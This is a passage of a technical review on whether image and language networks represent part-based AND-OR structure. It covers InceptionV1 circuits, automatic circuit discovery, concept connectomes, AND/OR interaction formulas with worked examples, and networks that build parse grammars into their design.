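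The researchers were surprised that training produced this solution when an easier one was available. A network could detect dogs' heads from any angle by responding to a jumble of eyes, fur and snout, regardless of their positions. InceptionV1 instead separates the two cases and then combines them. In a note, the researchers add that some parts of the head also influence the later head detectors directly, bypassing both pathways. The AND-OR graph therefore simplifies this circuit by omitting some of its connections.

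Merging also happens much earlier, in the second layer of InceptionV1, where some units respond to an edge regardless of which side is dark. They receive positive weights from pairs of first-layer units that detect the same edge with light and dark reversed. This is an OR over two patterns with opposite pixel values, so no single template in the first layer could match both.

### What weights add to activations

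Finding a dog's head in a layer's activations doesn't show that the layer has a unit, or even a feature, for dogs' heads. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of a layer that detects snouts, fur and eyes, just before the layer with a head detector. A program trained to predict dogs' heads from the earlier layer will succeed because it can combine the snout, fur and eyes itself, which makes it look as if the network had already assembled the head. Fitting a part graph to activations can mislead in the same way, since the graph can do some of the assembling.

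Weights help avoid this error because one layer affects the next through them. In a circuit, unlike in the explanatory graph, a link from wheel to car means that the wheel unit's activation is added into the sum that determines the car unit's activation.

Weights are of little use, however, without knowing what the units at each end respond to. Olah and colleagues combine several kinds of evidence to find this out. In feature visualisation, a program adjusts the pixels of an image to raise a unit's activation as far as possible. Everything in the resulting image is there because it raised the activation, so the method shows what causes the unit to activate, not just what correlates with it. Photographs that strongly activate the unit show what it responds to in practice, and may reveal a second, unrelated pattern. The researchers also test the unit on synthetic images and rotated photographs,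 and check whether later units use the feature sensibly.

Researchers have examined the curve detectors most thoroughly. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studies ten units in mixed3b, focusing on unit 379. Many of the photographs that activate this unit most strongly show clocks, but tracing its activation back through the weights showed that the curved edge was responsible. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The images that strongly activated the unit nearly always contained curves of the right orientation, and simple drawings of curves raised its activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average.

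The weaker activations were harder to interpret. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total activation over the whole dataset. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise, and they found faint curves in many of the images labelled as unrelated. Barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve could also change the unit's activation by several standard deviations.

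In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation more strictly by building a small network from it. They set the weights by hand to detect edges, then lines and short curves, and finally longer curves. On synthetic curves of many radii and orientations, the hand-made units approximated the learned ones, although they matched them less well on colour and texture. The experiment shows that assembling curves from smaller pieces is enough to produce most of the behaviour. It is strong evidence about ten units near the input, but nobody has published a comparable reconstruction of the car or dog-head circuit in this series.

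Even reading the weights involves some simplification. Many InceptionV1 units receive input through two successive sets of weights, and the published grids multiply these together, ignoring the threshold between them. Weights also don't show how often a connection matters. A large weight from a rarely active unit has little effect on the response to most images, and the result may not affect later layers. *Zoom In* argues that circuits are falsifiable because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. The researchers planned such edits for the dog-head circuit but did not include any in the essay.

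### Finding circuits automatically

Tracing circuits by hand takes too long for a whole network. Rajaram and colleagues therefore wrote a program that finds a circuit from example photographs. For a unit m in one layer and a unit n in the next, it computes

score(m, n) = average of |aₘ| · ∂‖aₙ‖/∂aₘ,

where aₘ is the activation of m, and the derivative measures how much a small increase in it would raise the activation of n. The average is over the photographs. A connection scores highly only if m is active on these photographs and n is sensitive to it. The program selects a fixed number of units per layer, then repeatedly replaces them with those that have the highest total score with the selected units in neighbouring layers, until the selection stops changing.

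With 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars and five units per layer, the program recovered the car unit in mixed4c and all three of its inputs from the manual study. It also found car units missing from the manual study. The researchers then replaced activations along the circuit's paths with activations from a photograph of a banana. This changed the network's output on sports cars more than doing the same to randomly chosen units, to units with large weights or to units selected by their direct effect on the output. The result helps confirm that the circuit matters to classification, but the test covered only one circuit and did not remove the wheels or windows separately.

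To test whether lower features drive higher ones, Rajaram and colleagues made a dataset with a known hierarchy. Each image shows two small photographs, such as one of a tabby cat and one of pyjamas, on a plain background, and the pair is the image's class. The dataset has 20 pairs made from ten concepts. They retrained InceptionV1 to classify the pairs, then searched its last three layers for a circuit for each concept.

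The researchers removed a concept by cutting the connections between the first two layers of its circuit. They set the circuit's first-layer units to zero and let the change affect only its second-layer units, while all other units in the second layer kept their original activations. Accuracy fell substantially on pairs that included the concept and rose slightly on the others. Removing random units, or units chosen for the size of their weights, had almost no effect. When they cut the sports-car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it still recognized the loafer but not the car, giving roughly equal probability to every class that included a loafer.

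This is the most direct evidence in the vision work described here that features for components drive features for wholes. The circuits for pairs also overlapped heavily with the circuits for the two concepts in each pair. Five units belonged to both the tabby–pyjama and the tabby–joystick circuits, much as cars and trucks can share a wheel node in an AND-OR graph.

But the experiment is a limited test of an AND-node. The network had already learned the ten concepts as ImageNet categories, and training on the new labels rewarded it for combining them. The two photographs could be anywhere on the background as long as they didn't overlap, so arrangement played no role. The result with the loafer would also look the same if each class added up the evidence for its two members. If each member contributes 1, the correct pair scores 2 before the cut and other loafer pairs score 1. After the cut,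 they all score 1, which is the same tie an AND predicts.

In the same paper, an experiment on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, comes closer to testing an OR-node. CLIP can classify a traffic light as red or green from the light itself or from words written in the image. When the words contradicted the light, CLIP was right only 3% of the time. Rajaram and colleagues used their program to find the circuit for reading the words, then removed it by cutting 6% of the connections in one layer. Accuracy rose to 87%. The two routes were separate enough that removing one left the other working. This was again a single circuit, and its alternatives were a picture and a word rather than two versions of a part.

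Large weights did not identify the ten concept circuits, which suggests that anyone who reads weights, as *Zoom In* does, should also check which connections are active on the relevant images and what happens when they are cut. This failure doesn't undermine the car circuit, which both methods found.

### Maps of whole networks

A larger survey, *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* by Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), replaces single units with concepts. Kowal and colleagues argue that earlier graphs of convolutional networks considered only object parts, assigned them to individual channels, and had no meaningful weights on their links. The explanatory graph of Zhang and colleagues fits this description. The VCC method splits photographs of one class into regions with similar activations, passes each region through the network alone, and groups the results. The centre of each group is a concept,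 which may be a colour, a texture, a part or a background.

The program then draws links between the concepts of different layers. It nudges the activations for a region towards the earlier concept and checks whether this would bring the later layer's activations closer to the later concept. The link's weight is the share of regions where it would, so if the nudge would bring them closer in 40 of 50 regions, the weight is 0.8.

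In VGG-16, the network Zhang and colleagues had fitted their graphs to, this method found a "wheel on the road" concept for the tow truck class. The concept's inputs in the layer below included wheels and patches of asphalt. In GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), bird concepts for the jay class drew on bird parts, tree branches and background. An AND-OR graph of these networks would therefore need nodes for scenery as well as parts. In the last layer, most classes had about two concepts, typically the object and its background.

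Kowal and colleagues built such maps for 50 ImageNet classes at four layers of each network, and for ten classes at every layer of three networks. The number of concepts peaked at around 20, about a third of the way through a network, and then fell. They tested the concepts by subtracting a randomly chosen one from the activations at each of the four layers. In all the networks, which included vision transformers as well as convolutional networks, accuracy on the class fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. (A vision transformer splits an image into patches and lets information pass between any two of them, whereas a convolutional unit sees only its neighbourhood.)

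The evidence for the links is weaker. Concepts with stronger paths to the class tended to raise its score more when the network was shown only the matching regions. But neither test checks whether removing the wheel makes "wheel on the road" disappear. A link's weight measures how often a nudge helps, not how much, and doesn't distinguish a required part from one of several alternatives. The maps suggest that lower concepts contribute to higher ones in many classes and several kinds of network, but they don't show which nodes are ANDs and which are ORs.

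*Zoom In* describes small circuits of named features, but the full circuit for a category may be much larger. In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) extracted a circuit for each of the 1,000 categories of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. They estimated how much each connection contributed to a category's output and removed the least important ones for as long as the circuit still identified the category almost as well. On average, they removed 45.3% of the connections and kept 90.9% of the original accuracy, so more than half of the connections remained. Most pairs of categories had highly similar circuits. Andrade and Konkle didn't identify the parts that these circuits use, so the result doesn't contradict a part hierarchy, but it does mean that a diagram with a few wheels and windows leaves out a lot of what AlexNet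 uses to recognise a car with its usual accuracy.

Researchers have since applied automatic methods to the individual connections of vision transformers. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) treats a transformer as a graph of its components and looks for a set of connections that is sufficient to recognise a class. It compares each photograph with a corrupted version that lacks the evidence for the object, swaps activations between the two, and keeps the connections that matter to the decision. But the nodes of this graph are pieces of the network's architecture, and one piece may carry many features. Turning such a circuit into a graph of parts would also require working out what passes along each connection.

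### Whether the published circuits are typical

*Zoom In* presents three circuits from a network with around 10,000 neurons, and these may be the three that happened to make sense. Olah and colleagues reply that they have spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons and found that the typical neuron, or at least some direction in its layer, is understandable. They also argue for starting small, because claims about a few connections are easier to check than claims about a whole network. But they admit that they have studied only a small part of a single model.

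The group later sorted all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers, about a tenth of the network and the part nearest the pixels, into families such as curve detectors and boundary detectors. The researchers studied some families for months and wrote whole articles about them, but they gave many neurons only a few minutes' attention and regarded some families as merely convenient groupings. Their evidence that the same features form in other networks also comes from early layers. For example, they found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a residual network, but called this evidence anecdotal. It gives no reason to expect the dog-head circuit in every classifier.

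Later work has shown that single neurons are an unreliable basis for such a census, because some respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues conclude that networks don't naturally divide into their architectural components. Researchers now often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied this method to the early layers and found curve detectors for orientations missing from the known family of curve-detecting neurons, even though that family was the best studied.

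The upper layers remain much less explored. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of features spread over more than one layer, and says that understanding all of InceptionV1 will take more work, probably with automated methods. The car and dog-head circuits are well-described examples of an AND and an OR, but nobody has counted how many such circuits the network contains.

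Such a count would also depend on what qualifies as a separate alternative. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes curves in InceptionV1 with a method that can give one feature several dimensions instead of a single direction. One such feature stayed active for curves of every orientation and represented the orientation as a position on a circle. On this account, the ten curve neurons are fragments of one continuous feature. An AND-OR graph can represent either description. It can have an OR-node over ten curves, or a single curve node with orientation as an attribute, just as Zhu and Mumford's nodes have position and size as attributes.

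## The view that a network's output is a short AND-OR formula over its inputs

Reading a circuit requires knowing what each unit responds to, which is hard when some units respond to several unrelated things. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University avoids this problem in its newer work by looking only at a network's input and output, whereas Zhang's earlier part graphs indexed activations inside VGG-16. The researchers hide some words of a sentence or patches of an image, record the output, and repeat this for every combination of words or patches. They then use the outputs to calculate how much each combination contributes.

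On this view, a few dozen contributions add up to the network's output, whichever of the input's words or patches are hidden. Each contribution is either an AND, which requires every word or patch in a set to be present, or an OR, which requires at least one. Because each word or patch is either present or hidden, AND and OR have exact definitions here, which they lack for units with graded inputs.

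### Masking and the AND interaction

*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) divides an input into n variables, such as the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. A network cannot take a missing value as input, so the paper masks a variable by replacing it with a fixed baseline value, often close to the variable's average over the dataset. The results depend partly on the baseline chosen. Let v(S) be the network's output when all variables outside the set S are masked. There are 2ⁿ such outputs, from v(∅), with everything masked, to v(N), with nothing masked. For a classifier, v is usually the log odds of the correct class, log[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability the network gives that class.

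Their standard example is the sentence "sit down and take it easy". The words "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down", which none of them means alone. If a network has learned the phrase, the three words should change its output by more than the single words and pairs within the phrase can account for. An AND interaction measures this excess. For two variables it is

w₁₂ = v(1, 2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅),

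and for any set S it is

w_S = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(T).

The sum runs over every subset T of S, including S itself and the empty set. The number of variables in S, written |S|, is the order of the interaction. The formula starts with the output for the whole set, subtracts the outputs with one variable missing, adds back those with two missing, and so on. Game theorists call w_S the Harsanyi dividend, after John Harsanyi, who used it in 1963 to work out what a group of players gains by cooperating.

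### Why the effects add up exactly

Ren and colleagues prove that the effects reproduce the network's output on every masked version of the input:

v(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} w_T for every S.

To predict the output for a masked sentence, we therefore add up the effects of all the combinations whose words are still present. The proof starts by writing out each effect as a sum of outputs:

Σ_{T⊆S} w_T = Σ_{T⊆S} Σ_{L⊆T} (−1)^{|T|−|L|} v(L).

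Now pick one set L and count how often v(L) occurs, and with which sign. It occurs once for each set T that contains L and lies within S. To form such a T, we start with L and add m of the d variables that are in S but not in L. There are C(d, m) ways to choose them, and each way gives v(L) the sign (−1)ᵐ. The total coefficient of v(L) is therefore

C(d, 0) − C(d, 1) + C(d, 2) − … = (1 − 1)ᵈ.

This is 0 whenever d is at least 1, so all these outputs cancel. When L = S, d is 0 and the coefficient is 1, which leaves v(S). The same alternation of adding and subtracting, known as inclusion–exclusion, lets us count the members of overlapping clubs without counting anyone twice.

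No other list of AND effects has this property. When everything is masked, only w_∅ remains, so it must equal v(∅). When only variable 1 is present, w_∅ + w₁ must equal v(1), which determines w₁. Repeating this step for larger and larger sets of variables determines every other effect, including the one for the whole input.

The theorem holds for any function, including an untrained network or a table of random numbers, because it uses 2ⁿ effects to match 2ⁿ outputs. The claim about trained networks is that nearly all of these effects are close to zero, so a short formula is enough.

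### Three inputs, four terms

Whether a formula is short depends on the operations it may use. Take a function of three inputs that returns 2 if inputs 1 and 2 are both present, plus 1 if input 2 or input 3 is present. This description has two terms. The AND interactions are as follows:

| Inputs present | Output v | AND effect w |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
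| 1, 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 |

For example, w₁₂ = 3 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 2, and w₂₃ = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The effects add up correctly for the whole input, since 1 + 1 + 2 − 1 = 3, but there are four of them. The formula expresses "2 or 3" as one point for input 2, one point for input 3, and a deduction of one point when both are present. The deduction keeps the point from being counted twice and does not mean that inputs 2 and 3 work against each other.

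An OR over m inputs takes 2ᵐ − 1 terms to write using only ANDs, so an OR over ten inputs takes 1,023. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, give the example of a network that recognises sky if any of many patches is blue. People would call this a single concept, but describing it with AND interactions needs a long list of terms.

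### OR interactions and the split between AND and OR

To avoid this, the group introduced a second kind of term. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, use the sentence "I think this movie is boring and disappointing". Either adjective is enough to make the review negative, and the effect disappears only if both are masked. They split the output into two parts,

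v(S) = v_and(S) + v_or(S),

and describe v_and with AND interactions and v_or with OR interactions. An OR interaction contributes its effect once if at least one of its variables is present, however many there are. The effect for a non-empty set T is

I_T = −Σ_{L⊆T} (−1)^{|T|−|L|} v_or(N∖L),

where N∖L is the whole input with the variables in L masked. This is similar to the AND formula, except that it begins with everything present and masks more and more. The minus sign at the front is there because masking removes the effect. In the example, v_or is 1 if input 2 or input 3 is present, so

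I₂₃ = −[v_or(1, 2, 3) − v_or(1, 3) − v_or(1, 2) + v_or(1)] = −[1 − 1 − 1 + 0] = 1.

All the other OR effects are 0, so a single term now does the work of three.

Li and Zhang prove that OR interactions alone can also match every masked output, but then it is the ANDs that become long. With ORs alone, "1 and 2" becomes "1, plus 2, minus (1 or 2)". A program therefore has to work out how to divide the output between the two parts. For each masked version S, it sets

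v_and(S) = ½v(S) + p(S) and v_or(S) = ½v(S) − p(S),

and adjusts the numbers p(S) to minimise the total size of all the effects, ignoring their signs. Minimising this total pushes weak effects to zero. In the example, four possible splits give these results:

| Split | Terms | Total size |
|---|---|---|
| everything in v_and | 4 | 5 |
| everything in v_or | 4 | 7 |
| half in each (p = 0) | 8 | 6 |
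| the AND in v_and, the OR in v_or | 2 | 3 |

No split can have a total below 3, because the effects must add up to 3 on the unmasked input. The procedure therefore recovers the two-term description. For real networks, the program may also change each output slightly if this makes the formula shorter. Li and Zhang suggest allowing changes of up to 5% of the difference between the unmasked and fully masked outputs.

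Because of the split, the list of effects is no longer unique. Chen, Lou and colleagues acknowledge in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) that different splits produce different interactions, and that nobody can establish the true split for real networks. The shortest formula is a reasonable choice, but two almost equally short formulas may attribute the same output to different combinations of words.

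An OR interaction also differs from an OR-node because it relates parts that are present in the same input. For example, when "boring" and "disappointing" are in the same sentence, the interaction measures how far one makes the other redundant. The alternatives under an OR-node usually replace each other, as spoked and plain wheels do. A photograph of a car with spoked wheels has no plain wheel to mask, so masking cannot show whether the network would accept plain wheels instead.

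### From a flat list to a deeper graph

In the 2021 paper, which predates the OR interactions, Ren and colleagues turn the list of AND interactions into an AND-OR graph. They first shorten the list by repeatedly removing the interaction whose loss least worsens the match with the network's outputs. The remaining interactions form a three-layer graph. The variables are the terminal nodes, each interaction is an AND-node above its variables, and the root adds up the effects of the AND-nodes whose variables are all present.

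To make the graph deeper, the program looks for groups of variables that occur in several interactions. If variables 5 and 6 often occur together, it creates an AND-node β for the pair, and the interaction {4, 5, 6} becomes {4, β}. It chooses these groups by minimum description length, the principle that the best description of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. The length of a graph is

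L = κ · H + D.

H is the entropy of the nodes available for building interactions. The probability p of a node is proportional to the total size of the effects that use it directly. κ is 10 divided by the total size of all the effects. D is the average code length of an interaction, where each node adds −log p to the length and stronger interactions get more weight in the average.

Suppose there are two interactions, {3, 5, 6} and {4, 5, 6}, each with an effect of 2, so κ is 10/4 = 2.5. Variables 5 and 6 each have probability 1/3, and variables 3 and 4 each have probability 1/6. Each interaction takes 1.58 + 1.58 + 2.58, or about 5.75 bits, to write down. H is 1.92 bits, so L = 2.5 × 1.92 + 5.75 = 10.55. After the program adds β to stand for the group {5, 6}, the interactions are {3, β} and {4, β}. β has probability 1/2, and variables 3 and 4 each have probability 1/4. Each interaction now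 takes 3 bits, H is 1.5 bits, and L falls to 6.75. At each step, the program adds the group that saves the most bits per variable. It stops when no group shortens the description, or when the best group occurs in only one interaction.

The new node is active when variables 5 and 6 are both present. It only helps activate the interactions above it and has no effect of its own on the output, so the deeper graph gives the same outputs as the flat list. The program looks for groups that recur across the interactions of a single input, whereas Zhu and Mumford looked for groups that recur across many images. It doesn't use the network's layers, so a level of the graph need not correspond to any stage of the network's computation.

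Ren and colleagues call the root a "noisy OR", but it adds the effects of all active interactions, including negative ones, so one output may depend on dozens of children at once. In the parse of the toy car, by contrast, the root took the better of the side view and the front view and discarded the other. If two interactions contribute 2.0 and 1.1, adding them gives 3.1, while choosing the better one gives 2.0. The graph is therefore closer to a weighted checklist than to a grammar with alternative ways to build the same thing.

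The graph also has a much narrower scope than Zhu and Mumford's graph for cars, which covers all the cars that the grammar permits. A graph for "sit down and take it easy" covers only the 64 masked versions of that sentence, and another sentence gets another graph. In such graphs, Ren and colleagues found meaningful phrases and the causes of some of the networks' mistakes. For example, in a network that judges whether sentences are grammatical, the phrase "John placed" lowered the score regardless of the rest of the sentence.

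The AND-nodes have no horizontal links, because masking leaves every word in its place. The network's output can still depend on word order. Ren and colleagues compared "it's just not very smart" with "it's not just very smart" in a sentiment classifier that reads words in sequence. The interaction of "just", "not", "very" and "smart" had an effect of −0.715 in the first sentence and 3.563 in the second. Each sentence's graph lists the four words without their order, so this dependence is visible only when the sentences are compared.

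### Recovering known formulas

Nobody knows the correct interactions for a real classifier, so Ren and colleagues also tested their method on functions whose interactions they knew. They generated 100 functions by adding and multiplying ten binary inputs, in the form x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆, with between 10 and 100 terms each. If an input activated m terms, they took the m interactions with the largest effects and calculated their overlap with the true terms (the number of interactions in both lists, divided by the number of distinct interactions across the two lists). The overlap was 1.00 for these functions and for a second group of 100 that included subtraction and an S-shaped curve. The Shapley interaction index, an older measure from game theory, scored 0.61 on the first group and 0.99 on the second.

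The perfect score on sums of products was expected. A product of binary inputs is an AND, so the uniqueness proof guarantees that the interactions are exactly the terms of the formula. The result confirms that the program works, but the test involved no neural network.

A third test did involve trained networks. The researchers wrote ten functions with ANDs and ORs over eight inputs, generated 100,000 random examples for each, and trained two kinds of five-layer network on them. The average overlap with the true terms was 0.97 for one kind and 0.98 for the other, compared with 0.87 and 0.90 for the Shapley index. Ren and colleagues point out that a network might have learned some other rule that fits the same examples, so a perfect score wasn't guaranteed. The result is good evidence that when a small network learns a rule made of a few ANDs, its largest interactions match those ANDs. But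 the score counts only as many interactions as there are true terms, so weaker, spurious ones don't reduce it.

### How short the formulas are

Ren and colleagues reported that 10 to 100 AND interactions were enough to approximate the output of most of their networks, which were small by current standards. Adversarial training, in which a network is trained on inputs slightly altered to mislead it, reduced the number of interactions needed.

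Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, extended the test to larger models and used both kinds of interaction. They tested four image classifiers, including VGG-16, on 1,000 photographs. They also tested language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 100 sentences, and PointNet, which classifies objects represented as sets of points in space, on 100 motorbikes. For the language models, v was the log odds of the next token (a word or piece of a word).

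Each input had only nine or ten variables, because the number of masked versions doubles with every variable added. For photographs, the researchers divided the activations of an early layer into a 5-by-5 grid, took the ten blocks with the highest average activation as variables, and never masked the other 15. For sentences, they chose ten words or phrases by hand. For a motorbike, they used nine parts, such as the seat and the front wheel, and masked a part by moving its points to the centre of the object.

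With ten variables there are 2,048 possible effects, half of them ANDs and half ORs. The average number of effects large enough to matter ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models and did not change much with model size. The researchers then kept the 100 largest effects, added a constant to make up for the average of what they had removed, and compared the result with the network's output on every masked version. The R², the share of the variation in the output that the formula reproduces, was 0.997 ± 0.002 across models.

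A short AND-OR formula closely fits a network's output. For an input with ten variables, about a hundred numbers reproduce 1,024 outputs almost perfectly, which would be impossible if the outputs varied at random. Zhang, Ren and Lou acknowledge that the fitting procedure favours short formulas, but it cannot produce a short and accurate formula where none exists.

How much this supports an AND-OR description is less clear, because the counts include interactions of order one, which involve a single variable and so are neither ANDs nor ORs in any useful sense. A network that added up separate evidence from ten patches would need only ten order-one terms, and its formula would be among the shortest. A low count therefore rules out many complicated functions but doesn't show that the network requires parts to occur together. Evidence for that would have to come from the strength of the interactions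 of order two and above. Seventy-nine terms is also small only compared with 2,048, and a person would struggle to read a formula that long for ten words.

### Two conditions for a short formula

Zhang, Ren and Lou argue that short formulas follow from two properties that people want a classifier to have anyway. Let v̄(k) be the average output over all masked versions in which exactly k variables are present. The conditions are:

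1. **Monotonicity:** v̄(k) increases with k, so the network becomes more confident, on average, as it receives more of the input.
2. **Smoothness:** |v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| ≤ C/n for some constant C, so the average gain from one more variable doesn't change abruptly.

The function of three inputs has averages of 0, 0.67, 1.67 and 3. They rise in steps of 0.67, 1.00 and 1.33, so the function is monotonic, and each step is only 0.33 larger than the one before.

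To get from these averages to the number of interactions, the researchers add up the effects of each order, keeping ANDs and ORs separate. Let M be the smallest total size of these sums that is compatible with the averages. If an interaction counts as salient when its effect is larger than ε, the number of salient interactions is at most

M / (η · ε).

The factor η corrects for cancellation between positive and negative effects of the same order. It is the total size of the sums for each order divided by the total size of the individual effects. In the AND-only description of the example, the effects of order one sum to 2 and those of order two sum to 2 − 1 = 1, for a total of 3. The individual effects have a total size of 5, so η is 3/5.

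The two conditions do not determine η. Suppose we alter a function of ten inputs so that it gains 1 for each of 22 pairs of inputs and loses 1 for each of another 22 pairs. The gains and losses cancel when averaged over all sets of the same size, so v̄(k) is unchanged for every k. Both conditions still hold if they held before, although the function may now have 44 more interactions. Zhang, Ren and Lou measured η rather than deriving it, and found that it was above 0.1 for 96.6% of inputs to language models and 86.9% of inputs to image classifiers. The proof therefore shows that the conditions limit the sums, and the measurements suggest that few effects cancel within those sums in the networks tested.

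An earlier version of the argument had three conditions. Ren, Gao and colleagues assumed that a network has no interactions above a certain order, that its average output is monotonic, and that its confidence doesn't fall too steeply as more of the input is masked. They checked monotonicity in three language models, using 1,000 sentences with ten words each as variables:

| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
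|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with monotonic averages | 89.9% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Interactions in these sentences | 29.1 | 50.7 | 30.2 |
| Interactions in the other sentences | 42.7 | 79.7 | 65.9 |

The sentences that violated monotonicity had more interactions, as the theory suggests, but still far fewer than the 1,024 possible ANDs. Monotonicity therefore isn't necessary for a short formula. The bound was also loose. Depending on the model, it allowed an average of 184 to 293 interactions, while the actual numbers were about 29 to 51.

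Some functions have no short formula. Suppose a network outputs 1 if an odd number of its ten inputs are present and 0 otherwise. Its average output alternates between 0 and 1 as inputs are added, so it violates both conditions. All 1,023 non-empty sets then have an AND effect, and the effect for the set of all ten inputs is −512, although the output never exceeds 1. Random noise in the output also spreads over many interactions. The noise is larger for interactions with more variables, because the effect of a set of ten variables combines 1,024 outputs. Ren, Gao and colleagues discuss both cases and conclude that the length of the formula depends more on the task than on the network's design. Their proof doesn't refer to layers or weights, so it applies to any system whose output meets the conditions.

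### How the formula changes during training

If training produces the interactions, they should change in a recognisable way as a network learns. Zhang, Ren and Lou trained a VGG-16 network from scratch for 256 passes through a dataset of small photographs and calculated its interactions at different stages. At first, interactions among many variables weakened, while those among few variables strengthened. After eight passes, most of the total effect came from single variables and pairs. Later, interactions among more variables strengthened again.

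*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) reports the same two phases in a variety of networks and tasks. The second phase began about when test error started to separate from training error, the usual sign of overfitting. A plausible reason is that an AND of seven particular patches is more likely to identify one training photograph than a kind of object.

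Fine-tuning, which trains an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples, seems to follow a similar course. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a model that has learned the phrase "laws of motion" as an AND of three words, an interaction that adds 0.41 to the score for "acceleration" as the next word. They compared the interactions in several models before and after fine-tuning. Within about the first 1,000 steps, the models mostly lost interactions, which tended to involve many words and to cancel each other out. Further training mainly added new interactions of the same kind. The surviving interactions usually involved few words and supported the correct answer.

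These results matter for the part-based view because they indicate which ANDs a network relies on. An object with many required parts would appear as a high-order interaction, the kind that the group associates with overfitting. The reliable part of the formula consists mostly of single variables and small combinations. But each variable is already a phrase, a block of the image or a part of a motorbike. The network may build it from many smaller pieces, and masking the whole variable at once cannot show whether it does.

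### Interactions without units

Zhang, Ren and Lou contrast their work with research on circuits. They argue that an interaction belongs to the network as a whole rather than to particular units, and that interactions may be more fundamental than units, partly because many interactions recur across inputs and models. The first claim follows from the definition of an interaction, which uses only the network's inputs and outputs. For example, one network might detect "take it easy" with a single high-threshold unit, while another spreads the detection over thousands of units. If the two networks give the same output for every masked sentence, they have the same interactions.

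This makes it possible to compare networks of different designs, which is difficult with circuits. It also means that interactions cannot distinguish the two networks in the example, or show whether either network built a larger phrase from a smaller one. Olah and colleagues read the dog-head circuit from the weights between layers, and its intermediate steps have their own units. The intermediate nodes in Ren and colleagues' graphs come from shortening a list.

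The group has become more cautious about what a formula represents. In 2021, Ren and colleagues wrote that matching every masked output guarantees that the graph encodes the same logic as the network. It is debatable whether such a match is evidence about the mechanism. In 2026, Zhang, Ren and Lou call interactions an "analytical lens". They accept that other representations are possible and that the formula isn't fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

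## The view that part structure must be built in

Part graphs, circuits and interaction formulas all describe networks after ordinary training. Other researchers doubt that such training produces parts explicit enough to inspect or reuse. They build AND-nodes and OR-nodes into the network beforehand, and training only determines what the nodes respond to.

One reason for doubt is that classifiers are trained only to give right answers. Wu and Song argue in *Towards Interpretable Object Detection by Unfolding Latent Structures* that a network therefore picks up whatever features reduce its errors, whether or not they are meaningful parts. In *Towards a Unified Compositional Model for Visual Pattern Modeling*, Tang, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that object parts appear in the middle layers of convolutional networks, but say the relationships between these parts remain unclear. Kortylewski,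 Liu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* that objects hide one another in too many ways for any training set to include them all, and that ordinary networks have no mechanism for discounting covered parts.

An operation that a designer calls an AND-node may not require all its inputs. Whether it does depends on its arithmetic and on how training changes the weights around it.

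### A network that computes a parse

Tang and colleagues start from an AND-OR graph and show that the steps for finding its best parse are also the steps of a feed-forward network, which passes values from layer to layer in one direction. A convolutional network scores the terminal nodes. Each OR-node then takes the best of its children,

S(u) = max [ b(v) + S(v) ],

where b(v) is a learned bonus for choosing child v. Each AND-node looks for every child in a small window around itself and adds up what it finds:

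S(u) = Σ max [ a(d) + w · S(v, d) ].

The sum runs over the children v, and the maximum over displacements d within the window. The preference a(d) for each displacement and the weight w of each child are learned. This is almost the parse of the toy car, with a(d) in place of the link between the car's wheel and window.

The OR-node always chooses one child, whatever happens in training, because it takes a maximum. The AND-node is less predictable, since w can be negative. Tang and colleagues intend negative weights for parts that count against the whole, such as a beak on a horse. But with a negative weight, the maximum picks the displacement where the beak detector responds least. A beak in one corner of the window then doesn't lower the horse's score, unless the learned preferences rule out the other positions.

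### AOGNets and the grammar of channels

Li, Song and Wu (2017), in *AOGNets*, use the grammar differently, as a plan for wiring a network. The basic block of an AOGNet cuts the channels of its input into N groups and treats them as a sentence of N words. A terminal node takes a run of neighbouring groups straight from the input. An AND-node joins two shorter runs end to end, and an OR-node adds up all the ways of obtaining the same run. For three groups, the graph looks like this:

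```
OR 123
├── terminal 123
├── AND 1·23
│   ├── OR 1 ── terminal 1
│   └── OR 23
│       ├── terminal 23
│       └── AND 2·3
│           ├── OR 2 ── terminal 2
│           └── OR 3 ── terminal 3
└── AND 12·3
    ├── OR 12
    │   ├── terminal 12
    │   └── AND 1·2
    │       ├── OR 1 (shared)
    │       └── OR 2 (shared)
    └── OR 3 (shared)
```

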